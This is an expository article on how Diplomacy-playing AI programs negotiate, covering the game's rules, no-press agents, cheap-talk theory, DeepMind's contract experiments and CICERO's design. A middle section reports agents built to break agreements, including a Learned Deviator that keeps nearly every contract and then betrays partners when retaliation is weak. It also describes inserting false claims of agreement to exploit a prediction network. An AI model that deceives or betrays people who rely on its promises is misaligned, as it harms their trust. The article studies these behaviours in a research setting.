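# Natural-Language Negotiation as an Action Channel in Diplomacy-Playing AI

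## Diplomacy, its three forms of play, and the programs that play it

Diplomacy is a seven-player strategy board game designed by Allan B. Calhamer and set in Europe on the eve of the First World War. Before each turn the players talk, mostly in private, and then they all move at once. Researchers in artificial intelligence have written programs for the game since the 1980s, and in 2022 one of those programs, CICERO, negotiated with people in ordinary English and did well. This makes Diplomacy a good place to study what changes when a program may say anything to the people it plays against. A chess or Go program can affect its opponent only through its moves, but a program that plays the full game of Diplomacy also sends proposals, reassurances, warnings and sometimes falsehoods, which people may act on.

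### The rules

Each player takes one of seven powers: Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia or Turkey. The map has 75 provinces, of which 34 are supply centres, and a power may keep one army or fleet for each centre it controls. Russia starts with four centres and the other powers with three. The first power to control 18 centres wins. Otherwise the game ends in a draw or at an agreed time limit.

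Renegade Game Studios' *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2023) allots thirty minutes of talk before the first turn and fifteen before each later one. Each player then secretly writes one order for each unit. A unit can hold, move to a neighbouring province or support another unit, and a fleet at sea can also convoy an army across the water. All players reveal their orders at the same time. The only luck in the game is the random draw of countries at the start.

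All units have the same strength, and a province can hold only one. If a German army holds Burgundy and a French army in Marseilles attacks it alone, the strengths are equal, so the attack fails and both armies stay where they are. Players call this a bounce. If a second French army, in Gascony, gives up its own move to support the attack, the attack has a strength of two against one, and the German army must retreat or disband. An English army in Belgium, which also borders Burgundy, could give the same support, because units can support those of another power. A power with only three or four units often needs a neighbour's support to make any progress.

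Support from another player's unit works only if the two players' orders match exactly. If an army in Bohemia supports a move from Munich to Silesia but the army in Munich goes to Tyrolia instead, the support is wasted. Players therefore have to agree on many details before they write their orders, including which unit goes where. But during negotiations they "may say anything they wish", and neither spoken nor written agreements are binding. The rulebook uses a lie in its example of a blocked move. Russia promises Germany that it will leave Prussia but orders its army there to hold, which keeps two German units from moving.

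Researchers usually score an unfinished game by the sum of squares. If player *i* controls *C*ᵢ centres, that player's score is

*C*ᵢ² / (*C*₁² + *C*₂² + … + *C*₇²).

In the opening position, Russia's four centres would be worth 16/70, or about 23 percent, and each other power's three would be worth 9/70, or about 13 percent. The seven scores always add to 100 percent, so an average player gets 14.3 percent, which is a useful baseline for most of the results below.

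### Three forms of play

Diplomacy players call their messages "press". *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* (Kramár, Eccles and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three forms of the game by the press they allow. In the standard form, called full-press Diplomacy here, players converse freely in natural language. No-press Diplomacy, also known as gunboat, allows no messages. In restricted-press Diplomacy, the players, normally programs, exchange messages in a fixed formal protocol. All three forms use the same board, orders and rules for resolving them. The next position depends only on the orders, so a message affects the game only if it leads a player to write different orders.

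In full press, players can write about anything. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) reports that most messages concern past and coming turns, alliances, or gossip about third parties, but some have nothing to do with the game, such as one player asking how another is doing.

*No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes how players in no-press games, who cannot exchange messages, use their orders as signals. A player can offer an alliance by giving another power support it did not request. On sites that accept impossible orders, Russia can suggest that France attack England by "supporting" a move from Paris to London that no army could make.

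These signals are a poor substitute for talk. Paquette and colleagues studied support orders given to another player's unit, counting one as effective if the attack or defence would have failed without it. In human games, orders supporting another player's unit made up between 12 and 15 percent of all support in every form of press, but the share of them that was effective rose from 7.7 percent with no messages to 12.1 percent with public announcements only and 23.6 percent with private messages. One would expect this pattern if talking helps players coordinate their orders, though it need not explain the whole gap, since different people may choose different forms of the game.

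The standard example of restricted press is the Diplomacy AI Development Environment, or DAIDE. A group of programmers started it in January 2002 so that their programs could compete, according to Diplomacy AI - Albert's *DAIDE* page. Programs build messages from three-letter tokens, which DAIDE's *Diplomacy AI Development Environment Message Syntax* arranges in levels from 0 to 130. Level 0 is no press. Level 10 adds peace and alliances, level 20 adds proposals for particular orders and for demilitarised zones, and level 80 lets one power accuse another of breaking its word. To suggest peace between England and France, a program sends PRP (PCE (ENG FRA)). The recipient can accept, reject, decline to answer or reply that it did not understand. If a negotiating message breaks the grammar, the server returns an error instead of delivering it.

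A program can still lie in this language by proposing a peace it will not keep, but it cannot plead, joke, or bring up anything beyond the board. These limits have two small gaps. The DAIDE document defines peace only vaguely, unlike a proposed order. The language also includes one free-text message, for notices such as connection trouble, which the server forwards to everyone. The document says this message should not be used for negotiation, though no grammar could enforce that.

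### From hand-written rules to imitation

Researchers call such a program an agent, meaning a system that takes in a situation and chooses what to do. The first Diplomacy agent may be only a legend. Danny Loeb, whose negotiation language was the model for DAIDE's, repeats a story that a program by Dave McDaniel played in the first postal game, in 1963, and was eliminated by the game year 1903. In 1982, Avalon Hill sold a computer version that could run a game but could barely play.

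Serious work began at the Hebrew University, where Kraus, Ephrati and Lehmann spent three years on an agent called Diplomat, which they presented in 1989. Its designers wrote its reasoning by hand, including the negotiation. *Designing and Building a Negotiating Automated Agent* (1995) reports that Diplomat consistently did better than humans. Looking back over the field, however, Kramár and colleagues judge that hand-written agents in general fell far behind human performance, both with and without communication. Albert, the strongest of the later hand-written agents, negotiated through DAIDE. Its programming notes, *Coding Press*, treat a peace agreement as the basic start to a relationship.

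Diplomacy is difficult for programs partly because a player has so many choices. An agent's action space is the set of actions it can take at a given moment, and in Diplomacy researchers count a player's whole set of orders for a turn as one action. A unit has about 26 valid orders on average, so a player with 17 units has roughly 10²⁴ possible actions, too many for any program to go through, while a chess player has fewer than a hundred.

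DipNet, the agent that Paquette and colleagues built in 2019, avoided this problem by imitating human players. They gathered 156,468 human games and trained a neural network to predict the orders a human would write in a given position. Such a network is a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in every situation. DipNet's predicted full set of orders matched the human's 23.5 percent of the time, a high rate given how many sets are possible. The training games came without their messages, and DipNet could play only no-press. It was still by far the best agent of its day. One DipNet playing against six copies of Albert won 28.9 percent of games, while one Albert playing against six DipNets won 5.8 percent.

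Researchers next added planning. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration*, a 2020 paper, improved a policy by repeatedly training it towards good replies to its own earlier play. Its variants scored from 13 to 27 percent when one copy played six DipNets. SearchBot, which Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, started with a policy that imitated human players and a value function, which estimates from a position how well each player will finish. Each turn, SearchBot listed the likeliest sets of orders for every power and simulated the results of different combinations, assuming that everyone would play like a human afterwards. Over hundreds or thousands of rounds, it shifted weight towards the orders that each player would have regretted not choosing. In 116 anonymous games on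 the website webDiplomacy, it averaged 26.6 percent and ranked 17th of 901 no-press players.

### Why self-play is not enough

SearchBot relied on human games throughout, whereas DeepMind's AlphaZero program mastered chess and Go without them. AlphaZero learned by playing against copies of itself (self-play), using reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different choices and becomes more likely to repeat those that brought a higher reward.

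Self-play works in chess because two players compete and one's gain is the other's loss. In this setting, suitable self-play methods approach a strategy that will not lose on average in a balanced game, whoever the opponent is. The program doesn't need to know its opponent's habits, because unusual play gives the opponent no advantage on average.

The argument fails when players have partners. Suppose France, with an army in Marseilles, and England, with one in Belgium, agree to drive the German army out of Burgundy. Either France can move in with England's support, or England can move in with France's. Both plans work, but if both armies move, they bounce, and if both support, nobody attacks. Each plan is an equilibrium, meaning that neither country can do better by changing only its own orders. A program that has trained only with copies of itself may settle on either plan, and its training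 gives it no information about which one people expect.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) tested how much this matters in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* by training an agent, DORA, without human data. They first trained it on a two-player version of the game, France against Austria. It took 87 percent of the points in 26 games against top human players, or 78 percent after a statistical correction for luck. They then trained a DORA for the seven-player game. A single DORA playing against six SearchBots scored 11 percent, below the 14 percent that equal players would average, while a single SearchBot playing against six DORAs scored 1.1 percent.

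The most informative result came from agents trained without human data. Bakhtin and colleagues trained DORA twice from different random starts, then placed one copy from each run in games with six copies from the other. The single copies scored 7.5 and 3.2 percent. Agents trained by the same method should be about equally strong, so weakness is not a plausible explanation for the low scores. The agents from the two runs seem to have learned different conventions.

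Self-play is still useful if it starts from, or stays near, human play. In the same study, an agent that began with networks trained on human games, and kept its human-derived suggestions for orders fixed during training, scored 36.3 percent against six SearchBots. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes Diplodocus, an agent that learned by self-play with a penalty for straying from a prediction of what humans would do. Two versions of Diplodocus played in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Among the 43 participants with at least five games, the two versions came first and third, and DORA came 32nd. The margins of error were too wide to show that either version was better than the best humans.

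DORA averaged 13 percent in that tournament, which is close to par. So a program with foreign conventions can get by among humans, at least when they share only a board. Foreign conventions are a bigger problem in language. Bakhtin and colleagues write that an agent that learned from scratch in a cooperative game with free communication "would almost certainly not converge" to English. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* notes that in earlier experiments, agents trained by self-play invented languages that served their task well but that no person could interpret. A program may lose some points through an odd habit in supporting armies, but it can't get a human partner to do anything with a message in a private code.

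A program for full-press Diplomacy therefore has to learn its language from people. Such programs use a language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which lets it write new text. Meta's CICERO combined a language model trained further on human Diplomacy messages with a planner developed from the no-press agents. In 40 games in an online league in 2022, it scored more than twice the human average. More recent programs skip the Diplomacy-specific training. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2026) gave general-purpose language models a written description of the board and let them negotiate and write orders. The larger models played best, but even one with 24 billion parameters, small by current standards, could reliably finish a game.

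## What free-form messages add to an agent's set of actions

A program playing full-press Diplomacy can submit orders and send messages. Each is an action channel, a route by which the program's outputs can change something. Orders are a closed channel because the rules fix every possible order and its meaning in advance. For example, "Munich to Burgundy" has only one meaning, and there is no order for asking a favour. Messages are an open channel because the program can send any text to a reader, who can act on it inside or outside the game.

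A message channel can also be closed. DAIDE's formal language is closed up to level 130. Its document then adds level 8000, where a message can be "any string of ASCII characters" (ordinary letters, digits and punctuation) and the grammar no longer rules anything out.

### Size and reach

An agent can have an enormous number of possible actions and still affect very little. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* estimates that a turn of Diplomacy allows between 10²¹ and 10⁶⁴ legal joint actions, each a combination of all the players' orders. Each one produces another arrangement of armies and fleets on the same 75 provinces. The reach of this action space, meaning the range of things in the world that the outputs can affect, is therefore limited to the board.

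Closing a channel does not by itself keep its reach small. Imagine a program that can show a person only two sentences, "Please hold in Venice" and "Please send me fifty euros". This channel is closed, since its designer wrote both sentences, and it allows only two actions, but one of them could cost a stranger money. Still, someone can inspect a closed channel's list of outputs, or the grammar that generates them, and work out its reach beforehand. Nobody can do that for free text, whose reach depends on who reads it, what they are able to do, and what a message could persuade them to do.

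*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) notes that players' discussions "may cover any topic", and contrasts CICERO with earlier agents for the trading game Settlers of Catan, which used a small, fixed set of signals. The paper also argues that CICERO's potential for manipulation through its intents, the planned orders that guided its messages, was limited to plans in a board game. It raises the possibility that others could use the same technique to defraud someone of money. The limit it describes applies to CICERO's intents, not to the free-form text of its messages.

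### How a message changes the board

Suppose France has armies in Paris and Marseilles, Germany has one in Munich and Italy has one in Piedmont. Burgundy, which borders Paris, Marseilles and Munich, is empty. France orders Paris to Burgundy with support from Marseilles. Germany also orders Munich to Burgundy, but loses by two to one. Italy can change this by attacking Marseilles from Piedmont. The attack fails, but it cuts the support, so France and Germany bounce and Burgundy stays empty. To keep France out of Burgundy, Germany therefore needs Italy to order an attack that Germany cannot order itself.

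Let *s* be the current position and *T* the rules that turn a position and everyone's orders into the next position. Let *V*ᵢ be player *i*'s estimated chance of winning from a given position. If *a*ᵢ stands for player *i*'s orders, *a*₋ᵢ for everyone else's and *m* for the messages sent this turn, then the value to player *i* of writing *a*ᵢ is

*Q*ᵢ(*a*ᵢ | *m*) = Σ *P*(*a*₋ᵢ | *s*, *m*) × *V*ᵢ(*T*(*s*, *a*ᵢ, *a*₋ᵢ)),

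where the sum runs over all the orders the others might write. No-press agents use the same formula without *m*. Adding messages changes only *P*, the probability that the other players write particular orders.

Suppose Germany's chance of winning is 20 percent if Burgundy stays empty and 14 percent if France takes it, and France takes it unless Italy attacks Marseilles. Without a message, Italy attacks one time in ten, which gives Germany a 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 14 = 14.6 percent chance of winning. If a message raises Italy's chance of attacking to six in ten, Germany's chance of winning rises to 17.6 percent. This three-point gain comes entirely from the change in Italy's orders, so a message that Italy ignores adds nothing.

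The formula leaves out anything a reader does away from the board. If Germany's message persuades the person playing Italy to give out a phone number, neither *T* nor *V*ᵢ includes that effect. This omission hardly matters for a closed language about orders, but it excludes most of the possible effects of free text.

### When costless talk can be believed

Economists call messages like these cheap talk, which Farrell and Rabin (1996) define in *Cheap Talk* as "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable messages that may affect the listener's beliefs". A promise in Diplomacy fits this definition when a player makes it, although the player's orders later show whether the player kept it.

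Farrell and Rabin argue that such talk can be believable even though lying carries no direct penalty, because people act on what they hear, and a listener with false beliefs may make a mistake that also hurts the speaker. They offer two tests of whether a statement about one's plans deserves belief. A statement is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. It is self-committing if the speaker has reason to carry it out once the listener believes it.

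Some Diplomacy proposals pass both tests. If France and England both want a German army out of Burgundy and France writes "I'll move in, you support me", France has no reason to mislead England about which of them will move. Once England believes the message and gives support, moving in is also France's best choice.

Promises of peace are harder to believe. Farrell and Rabin discuss a game they credit to the game theorist Robert Aumann, in which two hunters each choose between stag and rabbits. They get 9 each if both hunt stag and 7 each if both hunt rabbits. If they choose differently, the stag hunter gets nothing and the rabbit hunter gets 8. A promise to hunt stag is self-committing, because a hunter whose promise is believed gets 9 by keeping it and 8 by breaking it. But it isn't self-signalling, because a hunter who secretly plans to catch rabbits also wants the other to hunt stag,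 which raises the rabbit hunter's payoff from 7 to 8. Aumann concluded that such a promise isn't credible. Farrell and Rabin take this argument seriously but suspect that talking would help the hunters anyway.

An agreement to leave a border undefended has the same weakness, because a player wants the neighbour to withdraw whether they intend to keep the agreement or to attack. If attacking a neighbour who has withdrawn is more advantageous than keeping the peace, the promise also fails the self-committing test. However, Farrell and Rabin remark that people seem to lie less, and to question each other less, than game theory suggests they should.

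Talk can still inform when interests partly conflict, but it becomes vaguer. In the model in *Strategic Information Transmission* (Sobel and Crawford, 1982), a better-informed sender in equilibrium reports only a range that contains the truth. Kono and Kandori (2021) later corrected errors in the proof that such equilibria exist and confirmed the result.

A small example shows why vagueness helps. Suppose Austria knows how dangerous Turkey is, on a scale from 0 to 1, and Italy thinks every value equally likely. Austria wants help, so it would like Italy to overestimate the danger by 0.1. Exact figures are useless because Austria would add 0.1 if Italy took them at face value, and 0.2 if Italy subtracted 0.1 to correct for this. Now suppose Austria can only call the danger "minor" or "serious", and Italy takes these to mean below and above 0.3. Italy's average estimates are then 0.15 and 0.65.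 If the true danger is 0.2, Austria would like Italy to believe 0.3, and "minor" comes closer to that. If it is 0.4, Austria would prefer 0.5, and "serious" comes closer. Austria therefore does best by using each word truthfully. If it wanted to exaggerate by 0.25 or more, no dividing line would work, and Italy would learn nothing.

A 2024 MIT OpenCourseWare lecture explains that talk has no value in equilibrium when two players' interests are exactly opposed. In theory, then, messages would add nothing to a two-player game such as chess. The seven scores in Diplomacy also add to a fixed total, but Germany and Italy can both gain at France's expense, so talk between them can have value.

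Negotiating through messages assumes that the listener understands the words. Farrell and Rabin point out that a speaker could use "swordfish" to mean one thing and "sauerkraut" another, provided the listener knew the code. There is also always an equilibrium in which speakers babble and listeners ignore them. People avoid this because they share a language and start from its usual meanings. In a formal protocol, the rules supply those meanings, while in an open channel they come from ordinary usage.

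### Contracts, and programs that break them

Kramár and colleagues at DeepMind studied how much a program gains from negotiating, and from breaking agreements, without natural language. They took no-press agents that had learned from human games and then by reinforcement learning, kept their networks fixed, and added procedures for agreeing on contracts about the coming turn. A contract restricts which orders each of two players may write. In an example from *AI for the board game Diplomacy* (Bachrach and Kramár, 2022), one player must move from Piedmont to Marseilles and may not move from Ruhr to Burgundy, while the other must move from Brest to Gascony.

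Kramár and colleagues tested two types of contract. Under a Peace contract, neither player may move into a province that the other occupies, enter or hold a supply centre that the other owns, or help anyone else do so. The contract takes effect if both players propose it. Each agent simulated the coming turn with and without peace and proposed peace if that gave it a better chance of winning.

A fully specified contract lists every order that both players will write. Each agent could propose one such contract to each other player. It then chose a single contract from those it had offered or received, and a deal required both players to choose the same one. An agent that asked for too much was therefore likely to lose its partner to someone else. To find offers that both sides might want, the agents looked for contracts with a high value of

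(*d*ᵢ − *d*ᵢ⁰) × (*d*ⱼ − *d*ⱼ⁰),

where *d* is a player's estimated chance of winning with the contract and *d*⁰ its chance without it. A contract that gives each player two extra percentage points scores 4. One that gives five points to one player and half a point to the other scores only 2.5. The agents also adjusted *d*⁰ for the deals each player might make elsewhere.

Kramár and colleagues first tested binding contracts. They mixed negotiating and silent agents in different proportions and ran 10,000 games for each comparison. With fully specified contracts, negotiators won up to 2.49 times as often as silent agents, and with Peace contracts they won up to 56 percent more often. Their advantage grew with the number of other negotiators. Both kinds of agent chose their orders with the same networks and search, so the difference came from the ability to make agreements.

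The researchers then let agents break contracts. A Simple Deviator agreed to contracts like any other negotiator, then chose its orders as if it had agreed to nothing. A Conditional Deviator looked for its best orders assuming that its partner would keep the contract, and broke the contract if doing so appeared advantageous. Both did better than negotiators that always kept their contracts, and the Conditional Deviator won two or three times as often. The Simple Deviator succeeded without any scheme for exploiting its partner, because the contract restricted only the partner's orders in practice.

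Kramár and colleagues tried two defences. Binary Negotiators made no further agreements with a player that had broken a contract with them. This reduced the deviators' advantage and sometimes reversed it. Sanctioning Agents went further. After a breach by player *j*, a Sanctioning Agent spent the rest of the game choosing orders to maximise

*V*ᵢ − α*V*ⱼ,

with α set to 1, so that lowering the deviator's chance of winning counted as much as raising its own. Such an agent would give up one percentage point of its own chances to take three from the deviator. When Sanctioning Agents made up most of the table, Conditional Deviators won less often than they did.

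Finally, the researchers built a Learned Deviator to play against six Sanctioning Agents. It kept every contract until the immediate gain from a breach rose above one threshold and the other players' power to retaliate fell below another. From then on it behaved like a Conditional Deviator. The researchers tried different pairs of thresholds, playing more than 40,000 games with each pair, and chose the most successful pair.

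| Result for the best Learned Deviator | Peace contracts | Fully specified contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts honoured | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Average turn of the breach | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of games with a breach | 101 turns | 110 turns |
| Games won, among those with a breach | 53.1% | 52.6% |
| Advantage in wins over Sanctioning Agents | 1.7% | 1.0% |

Sanctions removed most of the benefit of breaking contracts, so the Learned Deviator kept 99.8 percent of its agreements. That figure gives every contract the same weight, however, and the Learned Deviator saved its breaches for when it had the most to gain. It won about half of the games in which it broke a contract, but the breaches may not have caused those wins, because the thresholds selected positions in which the other players had little power to respond. Kramár and colleagues note that people sometimes play this way too, keeping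 their promises until one decisive breach late in the game.

The defence may also be unstable. Punishing a deviator also hurts the punisher, so agents that continued to learn might stop punishing or begin to break contracts themselves. The researchers found that the population of Sanctioning Agents was only near an equilibrium. They suggest that repeated games against the same opponents, or a reputation system, might help.

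These agents could not flatter, invent a grievance or claim to be trustworthy. They still profited from breaking promises, because this requires only a non-binding agreement and a partner who relies on it. Promise-breaking is therefore a risk in closed channels as well as open ones. However, a breach is easy to detect in the closed channel, because an agent can check whether an order is in the set the contract allows. Both defences depended on this check.

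### What a closed language leaves out

The contracts in these experiments covered only orders for the coming turn, but a closed language can express much more. At its higher levels, DAIDE has tokens for conditional offers, favours owed, and demands that carry a threat of worse relations. A program can ask another to explain a broken promise, and the other can reply with SRY, for "I'm sorry". A program can also forward a message from a third player, though the document warns that the forwarded message may not be genuine. It can ask why another program holds an opinion, and one standard answer is POB, "the position on the board".

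A closed language such as DAIDE can express some feelings and reasons as well as plans, but only those its grammar provides for, and every apology in it is identical. Brown and colleagues print two opening messages that Diplomacy experts wrote as models of style for CICERO. In one, Austria offers Germany a demilitarised zone in Tyrolia and Bohemia, which DAIDE can express exactly as PRP (DMZ (AUS GER) (TYR BOH)). But Austria also writes that it always likes to see Germany doing well, and DAIDE has no equivalent for this. In the other message, Austria recommends an alliance to Turkey partly because "nobody ever expects it". A program could propose the same alliance in DAIDE, but it couldn't give that reason.

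What a language can express may also change what people reveal. Farrell and Rabin imagine an employee who knows which of two jobs needs doing. Her employer will hire her for that job if it finds out which one it is, but will make her a manager, which she prefers, if it remains uncertain. If she can send only "Job 1" or "Job 2", and her employer believes whichever she sends, she does best to tell the truth, because the right job suits her better than the wrong one. In ordinary English she can say "I won't tell you" and become a manager. DAIDE has a token that means "none of your business", but its designers had to think of it in advance, whereas speakers of an open language can make up replies as they need them.

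An experiment with people suggests that the words around a promise matter too. Charness and Dufwenberg (2008), in *Broken Promises*, used a form of trust game, in which one player decides whether to rely on another who could profit by letting the first one down. Players in their earlier work could write free-form messages, but here they could send only a bare promise or nothing, and the bare promises were much less effective at producing cooperation. The comparison doesn't show which feature of free text made the difference. Perhaps the reasons or the friendly tone helped, or a promise carries more weight when its author has chosen the words. Reducing a negotiation to its commitments seems to discard something that affects how people behave.

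### One negotiation in three forms

In the position described earlier, Germany wants Italy to attack Marseilles so that France cannot take Burgundy. Italy has little reason to agree, since its attack will fail and France will resent it.

In the silent game, Germany can move Munich to Burgundy and hope that Italy attacks France too, or it can try to signal through its orders. On a site that accepts impossible orders, it could order Munich to support a move from Piedmont to Marseilles, which is too far away. Italy might take the hint, but would see it only after everyone's orders were revealed, and France would see it too. Unlike cheap talk, the signal would also use up Munich's order, so Munich could not contest Burgundy that turn.

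With a fully specified contract, Germany can propose that it move from Munich to Burgundy while Italy moves from Piedmont to Marseilles. If Italy's simulations show no gain, Italy will refuse, and Germany cannot offer to return the favour later because the contract ends with the turn. In DAIDE, Germany could add a debt by sending PRP (AND (XDO ((ITA AMY PIE) MTO MAR)) (XOY (GER) (ITA))), which proposes that Italy attack Marseilles and that Germany owe Italy a favour, without specifying how large the favour is or when Germany will return it.

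In free text, Germany might write: "Hit Marseilles this turn. You won't get in, but if France takes Burgundy he'll be strong enough to come for you next. I've never stabbed an ally, and I still haven't forgiven him for our last game." ("Stab" is the players' word for betray.) The requested order is the same as before. Italy can check the argument about France against the map, but may have no way to check Germany's record or grudge. Germany could also offer to read through the thesis Italy mentioned last week. The person playing Italy might attack Marseilles for that reason alone, even though the offer concerns something no order could affect.

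| What Germany might want to convey | Orders only | Contract or formal protocol | Free text |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I will move to Burgundy this turn" | No; Italy sees the move afterwards | Yes, exactly | Yes, exactly or vaguely |
| "Attack Marseilles this turn" | Only as a hint, too late for this turn | Yes | Yes |
| "I will repay you later" | No | Not in a one-turn contract; DAIDE can record a debt | Yes, on any terms |
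| Why France is the greater danger | No | Only through the reasons in the grammar | Yes |
| Anger, friendship or regret | Only by implication | Only through fixed tokens, such as "sorry" | Yes |
| Claims about Germany's own character or past | No | Very few | Yes, true or false |
| Offers and requests beyond the game | No | No | Yes |
| A guarantee that Germany will keep its word | No | Only if the rules make contracts binding | No |

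Free text also makes it harder to tell whether Germany kept its word. If Germany signs the contract and then sends Munich to Tyrolia, a program can detect the breach by comparing two lists of orders. But if Germany has only written "I'll do what I can about Burgundy", Italy first has to decide what that sentence committed Germany to.

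## How CICERO turned plans into messages

On its own, a language model trained on Diplomacy messages can write a convincing proposal, but the orders it proposes may be foolish or even illegal. CICERO therefore used a planner to find good orders and passed them to the language model as an intent. Each intent listed orders for CICERO and for the player it was writing to, and the language model wrote a message to match.

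Meta's announcement of the system, *CICERO* (2022), describes four steps. CICERO predicted everyone's orders from the board and its conversations, then used planning to improve those predictions and form an intent. The language model wrote several candidate messages based on that intent, and filters removed those that made no sense, contradicted the intent or seemed likely to harm CICERO's position. CICERO planned again whenever it sent or received a message, so its plan could change several times within a turn.

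### The language model

The website webDiplomacy gave Meta records of 125,261 games after removing details that could identify the players. According to Bakhtin and colleagues, 40,408 of these games included messages, for a total of 12,901,662 messages.

Meta's team started with R2C2, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) that had learned general English from internet text. They trained it further to predict the messages in the Diplomacy games. According to *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022), the model's input for each prediction included the sender's conversations with all six other players, the board, earlier orders, the time since the last message and the sender's skill rating from 1 to 5. When CICERO played, the team set the rating to 5, roughly the top 20 percent, so that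 its messages would resemble those of stronger players.

This training only taught the model to give a higher probability to the words a person had written. It did not measure whether a message had worked.

Opening messages were a weak point because the model had no conversation to continue. The team inserted two of the experts' example openings into the message history, as if CICERO had already sent them to other players. In a blind comparison of 121 pairs, judges preferred the openings written this way 73 percent of the time.

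### Labelling old messages with intents

Bakhtin and colleagues define a message's intent as the orders its sender and recipient would most probably give, now and over the next few turns, if neither wrote anything more. To train the model to follow an intent, the team needed examples that paired each message with its intent, but the game records contained messages and orders without the plan behind each message.

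Using the orders that the two players later submitted as the label would be simplest, but it could train the model to write deceptive messages. If England promised to support France into Belgium and then attacked France instead, the model would learn that players who plan an attack write friendly promises, and it might write the same promise whenever CICERO planned an attack. The label would also fail to match the message when an honest player changed plans later in the turn.

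The team instead trained a separate model to infer orders from conversations, and used it to label every message. Before training it, they tried to remove dishonest turns from its data. They had no list of lies, so they used a language model to estimate how likely a player was to open the next turn with a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn". They then dropped the 5 percent of turns with the highest scores.

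When CICERO's developers labelled a message, they hid everything written after it so that later changes of plan could not affect the result. They also added invented lines in which both players confirmed that they had entered the orders, which pushed the labelling model towards orders that fitted the message. On a test set of 194 hand-labelled messages, a basic version of the model found the right orders 77 percent of the time. Starting from a model already trained on Diplomacy messages raised this to 87 percent, adding the invented confirmations raised it to 93 percent, and removing suspicious turns raised it to 97 percent.

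The team removed those turns only from the labelling model's data, so the model that wrote CICERO's messages still learned from conversations that contained lies. But the labels tended to pair a lie with the orders that would have made it true. The message-writing model therefore learned to match its messages to the intent it received, even when the people it imitated had lied.

Two expert players who co-wrote the CICERO paper rated messages for 126 positions they had chosen as interesting. They knew a program had written all the messages, but not which version had written each one. The figures below are for messages before filtering.

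| Information given to the language model | Consistent with the board | Consistent with CICERO's plan | Better than an average human's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations only | 61.9% | 76.2% | 20.6% |
| Conversations and board | 84.1% | 83.3% | 29.4% |
| Conversations, board and intent | 87.3% | 92.9% | 37.3% |

Information about the board accounted for most of the improvement in describing it. Adding the intent did more to make messages match the plan, although about one in fourteen still didn't.

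### Predicting what people will do

CICERO started planning from an anchor policy, a prediction of what humans would do. A network trained on human games produced this policy by predicting every player's orders from the board and one player's conversations.

On its own, such a network is easy to exploit. Meta's announcement gives the example of a player who writes, "I'm glad we agreed that you will move your unit out of Paris!" when no such agreement exists. People in the training games usually wrote such things after a real agreement, so the network may predict that the unit will leave Paris even when leaving would be a blunder. Brown and colleagues describe a similar case. The network first gave a 94 percent probability to England taking an army by sea to Norway. Russia then thanked England for agreeing to send the army to Belgium, though England had never agreed to this, and the network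 gave Belgium 85 percent.

CICERO corrected these predictions with a planning method called piKL, which Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, had developed for games without messages. piKL assumes that each player wants a high score but also tends to play as humans usually do. Player *i* therefore chooses a policy πᵢ to maximise

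*U*ᵢ = *u*ᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − λ *D*(πᵢ ‖ τᵢ).

Here *u*ᵢ is the player's expected score, π₋ᵢ is how the others play and τᵢ is the anchor policy. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are the same. The anchor strength λ sets the size of the penalty for departing from human habits.

The calculation runs in rounds. In each round, piKL gives every possible set of orders *a* a probability according to the rule

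π(*a*) ∝ τ(*a*) × exp(*Q*(*a*) / λ),

where *Q*(*a*) is the average score that *a* would have earned against the other players' policies in earlier rounds. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1. The prediction is the average over all rounds. Because piKL updates the players' policies together, the values of *Q* change as their predicted play changes.

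One step is easy to work through if the others' play stays fixed. Suppose England can retreat or attack. The anchor policy gives retreat a probability of 0.8, and retreating is worth an expected score of 0.15. Attack has an anchor probability of 0.2 and a value of 0.18. With λ = 0.01, the predicted chance of attack is

0.2 × *e*¹⁸ / (0.8 × *e*¹⁵ + 0.2 × *e*¹⁸) ≈ 83 percent.

With λ = 0.1, the exponents shrink to 1.5 and 1.8, and the chance of attack is only about 25 percent. Raising an action's value by λ multiplies its odds by *e*, or about 2.7. Attack's advantage of 0.03 is three times λ when λ is 0.01, but less than a third of λ when λ is 0.1.

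If two actions have the same value, the exponential terms cancel and their relative probability depends only on the anchor policy. CICERO's developers, answering questions online as MetaAI_Official in December 2022, said that when every move led to the same loss, CICERO would therefore play like a human and might retaliate against whoever had attacked it.

Jacob and colleagues tested several values of λ in no-press Diplomacy. With λ = 0.1, piKL predicted human orders about as well as pure imitation did, but scored 1.4 times as much in games against six imitating agents. With λ = 0.001, which gives a weaker pull towards human play, it was less human-like but still beat planning without an anchor by about 5 percent in score and 6 percent in prediction accuracy.

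CICERO used six values of λ from 0.001 to 0.3, each equally likely. In their work on Diplodocus, Bakhtin and colleagues interpret the values as types of player, from those who follow habit to those who calculate. In the example above, mixing all six equally gives England a 62 percent chance of attacking. CICERO also raised λ when a position's outcome was more uncertain, and multiplied it by ten on the first turn so that its openings would be as varied as people's.

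### Private conversations and CICERO's own orders

CICERO's planning also had to keep conversations private. If CICERO, playing Italy, tells Austria about a move to Venice, a simulated France must not act on that information. CICERO therefore ran piKL separately for each of the other six players, using only its conversation with that player. Each run lasted 256 rounds and compared about 35 plausible sets of orders for each of the two players. Orders for the remaining five came from a faster policy that ignored messages.

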